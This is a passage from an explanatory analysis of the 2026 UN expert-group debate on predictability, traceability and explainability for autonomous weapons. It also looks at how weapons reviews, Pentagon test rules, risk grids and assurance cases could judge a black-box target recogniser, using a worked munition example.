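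The group debated this paragraph in Geneva in the week of 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) consists of unofficial transcripts made with speech-recognition software. They contain obvious mishearings, so they are more reliable for a delegation's argument than for its exact wording. The paragraph with the four words was numbered 39(c) in July, 40(c) in the Chair's later suggestions and 39(c) again in the draft of 3 September, so "the predictability paragraph" is a simpler name for it.

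In August the Chair had suggested removing the word "adequately" from this paragraph, which some delegations found ambiguous, and extending the requirement from the weapon's operation to its effects. The second change was important because a weapon such as a landmine can operate predictably but have unpredictable effects.

### The case for all four terms

Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the paragraph. Elsewhere, the draft required people to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether its use would comply with IHL. The delegate argued that people can do this only if the weapon is predictable, so that they can anticipate its behaviour. Their judgement is meaningful only if the weapon is also reliable, which the delegate took to mean that it consistently behaves as anticipated. The draft also required states to hold individuals accountable and to investigate possible violations.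 In Pakistan's view, states can do neither unless traceability and explainability are built into the weapon.

The argument about predictability closely follows lawyers' reasoning that Additional Protocol I implies a duty to foresee an attack's effects. Switzerland's delegate made the same point the next day, according to the United Nations transcript, by asking how anyone could assess collateral damage without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other state present, thought the requirement was common sense. Its delegate said that any responsible user has an interest in a system being reliable and predictable.

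However, consistency is a weak definition of reliability. If the munition's recogniser labelled every ambulance of a certain model "military", it would be consistent but wrong about that model every time.

Pakistan's argument about accountability supports traceability better than it supports explainability. If the munition hit a minibus, investigators with good records of the launch and of what the crew had been told could hold the crew responsible for choosing a busy road, even if nobody found out why the recogniser misidentified the minibus. They would need an explanation mainly to prevent related errors.

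### Four words without definitions

Russia's delegate said his government still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them in practice. He offered to help define the terms and said Russia would have difficulty accepting them without definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported the aim of predictable and reliable weapons but pointed out that the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of most of the terms.

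Russia's complaint was justified, as the discussion of the word "traceable" showed, but there are reasons to doubt its motives. A few days after the session, its delegate told a preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing arguments for any new restrictions on such weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Demanding definitions is also a convenient way to delay a text that has to be finished by Friday.

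When Turkey argued that it would be hard to establish which individual was responsible for an autonomous attack, the Chair replied that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability. That afternoon, the British delegate said the term generally means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker, according to the United Nations transcript. Britain considered this so close to explainability that it proposed using only the word "explainable". Under the Pentagon's principles, traceability partly means that Pentagon staff have an appropriate understanding of the system. A state could therefore have accepted the word in one sense and later found that others expected something else.

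On Thursday, a representative of Nottingham University offered definitions of all four terms. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Reliability would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Explainability would mean understanding those outputs, behaviour and performance under the same conditions.

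These definitions would have answered much of Russia's complaint. They separate reliability from predictability in roughly the way the ICRC does, so being right 99% of the time would not by itself make the munition predictable. The limit to "foreseeable conditions" is helpful, because nobody can test for conditions they cannot foresee. The definition of explainability is the least clear. An engineer who knew that the recogniser does badly at dusk would understand something about its performance, but might not know why it does badly. States would have had to decide in the one remaining day whether that was enough.

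### Is there a duty to understand a weapon?

The United States objected to the paragraph for a different reason. Its delegate said there should be no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, because IHL contains no such norm. In the American view, understanding matters only so far as it helps an attacker comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The delegation proposed a replacement under which states should, "as appropriate", ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects in different circumstances, and can use it in compliance with the rules on attack. States would do this through testing and evaluation, including simulations, to assess the weapon's reliability, including that of the functions that identify, select and attack targets. The replacement did not contain the words "predictable", "traceable"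 or "explainable".

The Americans were right that no article of IHL requires a commander to understand a weapon for its own sake. Linking the duty to its purpose would also make it easier to apply, because the crew would know they must understand whatever affects whether an attack is lawful. Several supporters of the original paragraph, including Pakistan and Ireland, were willing to add such a link. Switzerland was also open to this but noted that the paragraph used "should" and could therefore recommend measures that go beyond existing law.

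The American proposal's weakness is that it relies only on tests of reliability, and the munition has already passed one. Testers could record its 99%, add a simulation with similar images and report that they had assessed the reliability of its selection function. Whether this met the proposed standard would depend on how strictly the state read the phrase "in different circumstances". A strict reviewer would ask for separate results at dusk, in villages and during the dive, while a lenient one could accept the average. The lenient reading would have been harder to defend if the proposal had included the word "predictable", because a crew cannot tell from an average what to expect on their own road.

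### Absolute or adequate?

Turkey objected to the Chair's removal of "adequately" from the paragraph. Its delegate said the text could now be read literally as demanding a guarantee of predictability that nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a person operates it. She said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and asked for "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible".

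No delegation defended absolute predictability. Pakistan's delegate said he was not seeking it and agreed that nobody could achieve it. Wallach had told the same states ten years earlier that predictability comes in degrees. Australia, Singapore and Britain wanted a qualifier, and Turkey's delegate named France and Norway among those who had made similar proposals in informal talks.

The Chair removed "adequately" because it was vague, and others wanted it back because the paragraph was unreasonable without it. Both criticisms were fair. Without the word, the requirement would have prohibited everything or, more probably, been ignored, but a reviewer cannot determine from "adequately" alone whether the munition passes.

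Australia's version came closest to solving this. Its delegate said a system should be sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. A reviewer can then ask whether a weapon is predictable enough for the judgement its users must make. A crew needs to know little about the recogniser to judge that an attack on a desert road closed to civilian traffic would be lawful. Before attacking on a village street, they need to know how the recogniser labels minibuses, ambulances and delivery vans, and if the weapon's makers cannot tell them, the weapon is not adequately predictable there.

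None of these qualifiers was a number. The convention's members had agreed on a numerical limit for mines, but it is easy to count the mines that fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A limit on recognition errors is harder to write, because the share of "military" labels that are wrong depends on the traffic as well as on the recogniser. A useful limit would have to specify which kind of error it covers and on what traffic. States could do that for a narrow class of weapon, such as munitions that attack tanks, but probably not for every autonomous weapon at once.

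### What the group adopted

The Chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September. It dropped "explainable" from the predictability paragraph and restored "adequately", but only to qualify "reliable", with "predictable" and "traceable" in a separate part of the sentence. The paragraph's introduction had required states to ensure an understanding of the weapon, which the Chair called difficult to ensure. They now had to ensure only that it "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript of his presentation.

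That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete the predictability paragraph, and that working with its concepts would take "quite a bit more" effort. Israel supported deletion and objected particularly to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Turkey complained that "predictable" was still unqualified. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep the remaining terms, and most said they could accept different wording. The Chair put the paragraph aside with six delegations still waiting to speak.

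On Friday evening the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday. The day before, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to keep the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says the final version contains none of them. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but its account fits the Chair's summary the following week, in which he listed measures on risk, human judgement and accountability and mentioned none of the four terms.

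Human Rights Watch writes that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to provisions with wide support. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots making a similar accusation. The debate supports this for the predictability paragraph, although Israel also asked to delete it and Turkey wanted to soften it. Under a consensus rule, a few objections can outweigh a large majority.

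Some of the paragraph's purpose survived in the Chair's summary, where the measures on risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That is close to the American proposal. Whether the munition could meet this requirement depends largely on what "understood" means. If it means that a trained crew can learn what the weapon attacks, where it performs badly and how often it errs there, good testing could be enough. Testing alone would not be enough if it means knowing why the recogniser labels one truck "military" and another "civilian". The first reading seems more natural, since the phrase refers to use and effects.

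The adopted text also describes the weapons it covers, and the Chair read out an explanation of that description before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The Chair distinguished this from cases where people have picked out a particular group themselves, such as one formation of vehicles. The munition's crew choose "military vehicles on this road" and let the recogniser determine which ones to attack, so their weapon is covered. Lawyers disagree on whether such a class can be a lawful "specific military objective", and the explanation does not settle the question.

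None of these elements is binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the stated understanding that they create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones. The report recommends only that states endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions.

### The ICRC's proposed bans

The ICRC wants a treaty with stricter rules. In 2021 it called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. This would not automatically ban a black box, because the standard applies to a weapon's effects. The munition could meet it on a closed road and fail it on a busy one, whatever its score on test images.

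In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC defended the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that the prohibition, read together with the predictability paragraph, put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The United States replied during the session that the prohibition was unclear and repeated what other rules already covered. The prohibition does partly repeat existing law, since an attack whose effects nobody can limit is already unlawful. But a state that accepts the rule in general may still deny that it applies to software with a high test score, and an explicit prohibition would make that harder to deny.

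The ICRC also asked for two limits that do not depend on measuring predictability. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC's paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carried soldiers before returning to civilian use. A weapon that had learned to treat the bus as a target could strike it after it regained its protected status.

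Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would do more to make the munition predictable than most of the wording the group debated. Its recogniser identifies targets by their appearance, which works better for tanks than for vans. If the munition could attack only tanks and other armoured vehicles, its developers would have a narrower task to test, and its crew would have a clearer idea of what it might hit. The army could no longer attack vans full of mortar shells without a person choosing them. The recogniser could still mistake a combine harvester for a tank, which would break the rule without anyone intending it, so testers would still have to measure how often that happens.

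An earlier version of the group's text included the restriction to objects that are military by nature. By July it had been dropped, and the ICRC was asking for it to be restored.

### The Review Conference in November

The convention's Seventh Review Conference will make the next decision when it meets in November 2026. The expert group has recommended that the conference endorse the group's elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General want the conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty, and the ICRC hopes these negotiations will begin in 2027. Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

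That is a majority, but the decision requires consensus, and the parties disagreed at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve anything and that the conference should authorise negotiations. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and thought each state should decide what form human control takes. Britain and China each supported a new mandate without saying it must lead to a treaty. Turkey had already said on the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

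Negotiators could restore the four words, since Ireland and other states said they regarded the adopted elements as a starting point. They would first have to define the words and say how much of each quality a weapon needs in a given setting. Even a quick negotiation would take longer than building a munition like the one in the example, so for some years its approval will depend on the officials who review it for the state that wants to use it.

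## How could a review before deployment decide?

A weapons reviewer works from test results and a description of how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the review but does not specify what evidence the reviewer must have or which results are good enough. Several legal scholars, including Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in Australia, have studied the review as a check on autonomous weapons. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite this work in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* but doubt that the review can do this job yet, because the treaty leaves its content so open. A state's own testers therefore have to supply much of the practical detail.

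### What American testers must do

Operational tests show how a system performs in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how US forces run these tests for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives engineers guidance on testing a system while it is still in development. The Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook for autonomous systems that September.

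Under the manual, developers use training data to set a model's weights and validation data to tune it. Developers and testers share a set of test data that may come from the same source as the training data. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data.

The munition scored 99% on photographs from the developers' own collection, so this is a result on shared test data. The manual would still require a result on the independent set, which could be much lower.

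Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. This measures predictability rather than accuracy, but testers could easily do it badly. A crew that predicted the recogniser would label all 1,000 test images correctly would be right 990 times without knowing anything about the recogniser. The useful figure is how many of the recogniser's ten mistakes the crew predicted.

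Some provisions deal with differences between the program in the laboratory and the one in the weapon. Developers often compress a neural network to fit a small computer, and testers must consider how this affects its performance. Testers must also try to deceive the system, and they are supposed to seek access to the training data and weights through the purchase contract.

The manual calls for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real targets that a system finds), but sets no minimum for any of them. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, until test methods for them mature, so it covers the munition's recogniser but not a targeting assistant built on a language model. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and recommends revising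 the measures as testing continues.

### The office that checks the tests

The manual came from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. The armed services' own agencies run operational tests, and the office reviews the plans and results for programmes on its oversight list.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. He estimated this would save $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office went from 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The oversight list shrank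 from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had merged or ended.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that they thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The warning is credible for AI, because a tester has to know a lot about neural networks to notice that a test set is too similar to the training data. However, the staff have an interest in giving this warning, since their office has just lost most of its people, and the audit gives no count of weapons that reached troops in this way.

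A cheap munition that an army wants quickly might also avoid the office, because the Pentagon has a fast-track route for prototypes and urgent purchases. GAO found that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The services could still test the others themselves, but they would be judging weapons they want to buy.

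Outsiders can now see fewer of the results. On 30 July 2026, the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This risk is real because a list of conditions in which a recogniser fails would help an enemy to defeat it. But the reports, along with GAO's assessments, were also the public's main way to learn whether weapons had passed their tests. At the end of August, readers still needed a military access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

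The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, may also change. In Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, agrees that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The administration requested $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million the year before.

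### Setting a pass mark

In his article for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby suggests that states may need to set trustworthiness thresholds for different uses of AI. A national policy would set the threshold for a class of system, testers would measure the system against it, and the weapons reviewer would apply the result. On the zero-to-ten scale he imagines, a system that decided whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and other uses of force would probably need a high or very high score.

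The idea would helpfully make officials choose the standard before they saw the results. But a single trustworthiness score would hide the conditions in which a system does badly, as the munition's 99% does. To be usable, a threshold would have to apply to a specific error in specific conditions. For example, it could require that the system label no more than one civilian vehicle in 10,000 as "military", in daylight and at dusk separately.

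Boothby also says that testers must list every factor that can make a system perform badly and test for all of them. Engineers could nearly do this for the older air-defence rule, but not for the recogniser.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon's reliability varies with where it is used and who uses it. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a marine who keeps sand out of it will get better results than a novice. Wood therefore thinks reviewers should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task when a particular user operates it. He also holds that a reliable system must at least be predictable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting.

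His argument is a good reason to reject the 99% as a general description of the munition. It also gives the reviewer something specific to approve, such as attacks on tanks by crews who have completed a certain course. But skill helps less with the munition than with the rifle. A marine can see sand in a rifle and clean it out. The munition's crew can choose where and when to launch, but their skill can't affect the labels after that.

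Wood calls it predictable misbehaviour when a missile that homes in on radar signals hits a civilian transmitter, and he blames the people who used the missile near one. This is fair because they knew what the missile would home in on. A crew whose munition hit a minibus because of its roof rack could not have known that roof racks mattered, so the blame would fall on whoever approved the weapon without finding this out.

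### Risk levels

Blanchard and colleagues start from the "predictability problem", which is that people can have only limited certainty about what an autonomous weapon will do once it is in use. They say that predictability comes in degrees, so it would be hard to decide which weapons a ban on "unpredictable" weapons should cover. They also argue that a reviewer should weigh predictability together with potential harm, since a very unpredictable system that can do almost no harm may be acceptable.

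One proposal adapts a method from climate science. A reviewer assesses the hazard (such as a recogniser that is easy to deceive), who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what could reduce the danger. The reviewer then uses a grid to rate the risk of a possible harm from its severity and likelihood. In the proposal's illustrative grid, a "serious" harm is a negligible risk if its likelihood is below 0.2, a high risk between 0.2 and 0.6, and an extreme risk above 0.6.

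Suppose a reviewer rates an attack on a civilian vehicle as serious. If the reviewer enters the recogniser's 1% error rate as the likelihood, the munition counts as a negligible risk. But when 100 in 10,000 vehicles on the road are military, an attack by the munition has a 0.5 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, which makes the risk high. When only ten in 10,000 are military, the chance is about 0.91 and the risk is extreme. The grid helps only if the reviewer enters the likelihood of the harm instead of that of a wrong label. Its lowest band is also too wide for weapons, because a munition that hit a civilian vehicle on one flight in six would count as a negligible risk.

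The method also adjusts for how much the reviewer knows, which is more useful. If the evidence for a low likelihood is weak, the reviewer can treat the risk like a strongly evidenced one in the next likelihood band up. The risk of a serious harm in the lowest band would then go from negligible to high. Weak evidence therefore counts against the people who want to use the black box. Reviewers could still disagree about whether evidence is weak, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that such grids involve subjective judgements and that theirs is only a starting point.

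They would then compare the risk with what a community is willing to accept, using a formula from legal theory:

weight = (I × a) / (C × b)

In this formula, I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important the weapon is in the particular case. The general importance of the principle is a, and that of the military interest is b. A higher result favours protecting the principle. The paper assigns no numbers to these variables because any choice could look arbitrary. Applying the formula to distinction raises a more serious problem, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks has no exception for weapons that an army badly needs. The formula fits proportionality better, since that rule already involves weighing.

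### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In the framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose, the main claim is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. For the munition, a developer might divide this into smaller claims:

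- The munition will stay over the approved stretch of road. The evidence would be flight trials, including some with jamming.
- Few civilian vehicles will be there. The evidence would be recent surveillance.
- The recogniser will seldom label those vehicles "military". The evidence would be results on the independent test set.
- Crews will know when not to launch. The evidence would come from exercises.
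- Somebody will notice if any of this stops being true. The evidence would be a tested plan for monitoring.

The 99% figure partly supports the claim about the recogniser but doesn't support the others. A reviewer can see this at a glance, which is the method's main advantage over a file of separate reports. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate teams can each approve a robot and still miss a danger. Security testers may check its software for known weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, without either group checking whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously.

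A tidy assurance case can look stronger than it is. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. The developer also usually knows the system best and has an interest in a favourable answer. Strigini warns that expensive safety analyses are "so often wrong", so a state should have someone outside the programme try to refute the argument before the reviewer relies on it.

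### Controlling the effects of a black box

Engineers and commanders can make a weapon's effects easier to foresee without understanding its recogniser, most dependably by restricting where it flies, for how long, and what it may attack. If there is a 10% chance that any civilian vehicle will be in the area during a flight, the munition can attack one on at most about 10% of flights, even if its recogniser labels every civilian vehicle "military". Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that defend ships, as autonomous weapons that can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour.

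Such limits are only as reliable as the information they depend on. A road that was empty on Monday may be full of refugees on Tuesday, so a short flight soon after surveillance is safer than a long one. Engineers can program a geofence, a boundary that the munition must not cross, but jamming may prevent the munition from determining its position. A limit on the type of target is weaker than a limit on area because it depends on the recogniser identifying targets correctly.

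Engineers can also set the recogniser to give no label when its confidence is low. Suppose that, on the road with 100 military vehicles among 10,000, this rule removes 10% of the correct flags and 90% of the wrong ones. Precision would then rise from 50% to about 90%. The rule will not help if the recogniser's confidence stays high when it is wrong, as happened with the US Air Force's targeting program. Testers should also report how often a recogniser gives no label, since a developer can raise its accuracy by having it skip the hard images.

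One common type of monitor for unfamiliar input compares the activity inside the network with its activity on the training images, and makes the munition hold fire if the difference is too large. This could catch snow, a broken lens or a new kind of vehicle. It is less likely to catch a minibus with an ordinary roof rack, since both are familiar, and an enemy may be able to design a disguise that fools both the recogniser and the monitor. Testers have to measure the monitor separately, since Corso and colleagues found that accuracy is a poor guide to how well unfamiliar input is detected. Boothby also wants testers to check whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not operating as designed. But a recogniser that relies on muddy tracks is not malfunctioning, so it would give no alert, and no operator is watching the munition's labels.

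Other monitors look for drift, a gradual change in the images that a whole fleet encounters. The manual requires testers to make sure drift can be detected promptly. Drift can be a sign that a test score is out of date, but detecting it usually takes many images, so the first few crews in a new season would get no warning.

Logs can help investigators correct the error rate that the reviewer relied on. If the munition transmits its last image, label and software version before it explodes, investigators can compare them with what they find at the site. However, jamming may block the transmission, and a log doesn't show whether the label was right, so an army that cannot inspect the site may collect thousands of logs without finding any mistakes.

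Finally, a review is out of date once the software changes. Suppose an update reduces the recogniser's errors from 100 to 50 on the same 10,000 images. It might have corrected 80 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Differential testing, which the manual lists among its methods, compares the outputs of two versions. Testers would find 110 disagreements and could study those to see whether the new version had got worse at something important, such as recognising ambulances. The manual requires plans for monitoring and criteria for new tests after deployment, and it calls for testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version.

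New reviews take time, and a crew waiting for approval may have to use a version that the enemy has learned to deceive. A state could shorten the review when the old and new versions rarely give different results on a broad test set. It should not skip the review, because both versions could score well and still fail on different vehicles. The army also needs a new review to use the same software somewhere else. Boothby notes that a change in the intended circumstances of use requires further legal advice.

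### One munition, two uses

Suppose the makers train a second recogniser to label ships as "warship" or "civilian", and it also scores 99%. Half the images in each recogniser's test set showed civilian ships or vehicles. A navy asks for approval to use the munition with the new recogniser against warships in waters it has closed to civilian shipping. An army asks to use the original version against military vehicles on a road where 100 in 10,000 vehicles are military.

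| The reviewer must know | What the 99% supplies | Missing for the sea area | Missing for the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the recogniser labels civilian objects as targets | At most 2% in the test | Results for vessels likely to stray into the area | Evidence for a far lower rate |
| How many civilian objects will be present | Nothing | Recent patrol records | Traffic counts by place and hour |
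| Whether appearance shows that an object is a lawful target | Nothing | How it treats hospital ships and crews that surrender | How it treats vans and buses |
| Whether a target belongs to the enemy | Nothing | Positions of friendly and neutral warships | Positions of friendly vehicles |
| Who is near the target | Nothing | Little, in open water | Where people gather along the road |
| When errors become more common | Nothing | Results in fog, glare and high waves | Results at dusk, in dust and in villages |

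The 2% is the worst case. In a test of 1,000 images, 500 would show civilian objects, and the recogniser would mislabel ten of the 1,000. If all ten mistakes were false positives, it would have mislabelled 2% of the civilian objects.

No law sets an acceptable number of mistaken attacks, so suppose both reviewers allow no more than one attack on a civilian vessel or vehicle in 1,000 flights. The navy's patrols have checked the closed area on 150 comparable occasions and found no civilian vessels. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, the chance of one being there is probably below 2%. Even if the recogniser labelled every civilian vessel "warship", no more than about one flight in 50 could attack one. The limit of one in 1,000 is therefore met if the recogniser mislabels no more than 5% of stray vessels, and its 99% score already indicates a rate of 2% or less on similar images.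 Testers could check the 5% limit with 59 independent pictures of fishing boats, ferries and other vessels likely to enter the area. If the recogniser labelled them all correctly, the result would support that limit with 95% confidence.

The reviewer could reasonably approve this use with conditions. Closing an area does not make every ship in it a lawful target, so the munition would still need its recogniser. Friendly and neutral warships would have to stay out, because the recogniser can't distinguish them from enemy warships. The approval would apply only while patrol records were recent, and would exclude ferry routes, since one mistake there could endanger hundreds of people. The reviewer would also need evidence about hospital ships and surrendering crews, or conditions that kept the munition away from them. Fog might make the recogniser miss more warships, but that would mainly be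 a military problem.

On the road, the munition would need 99.9% precision to hit a civilian vehicle on no more than one flight in 1,000. Civilian vehicles pass all the time there, so its recogniser could label only about one in 100,000 of them as "military". The 99% score shows only that this rate was 2% or less in the test, and 2% is 2,000 times too high. To confirm the lower rate, testers would have to show the recogniser about 300,000 independent civilian vehicles without a mistake, and those vehicles would have to resemble the traffic in a war that may not have started.

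The reviewer should therefore refuse this use. The army could then propose closing the road to civilians or attacking only armoured vehicles, and either change would need its own tests. It could also have an operator approve each target, although an operator would not catch every error. The verdicts differ because patrols at sea keep the risk low even if the recogniser does badly, while on the road the risk depends almost entirely on the recogniser.

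### When a predictable weapon does the harm

Conroy argued at an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference that focusing on predictability is "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". In her view, people planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars, and the AI did exactly what they asked. She also said that decision-makers will probably disagree about what is predictable enough, depending on their military objectives.

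She names no cases, but the Israeli officers' account of Lavender would fit if it is accurate, since they said the army knew about one name in ten was wrong. A more predictable system would not have stopped commanders who had accepted that rate, and it might help someone who wanted to harm civilians. Preventing such attacks depends on the orders commanders give, the civilian losses they accept and whether anyone punishes unlawful attacks.

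The objection is correct that a predictable weapon can still do terrible harm, but that does not make predictability unimportant. A review could prevent the munition from killing civilians on the mixed road whom nobody intended to attack. It would also leave a record of what commanders knew. If that record included a warning that half the attacks on this road would hit civilian vehicles, a commander who launched anyway could hardly call the result an accident.

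Conroy considers stronger weapons reviews one of the easiest improvements. She also wants armies to invest in better knowledge of where civilians are during a war. Without that knowledge, a reviewer could not have approved even the attacks at sea.
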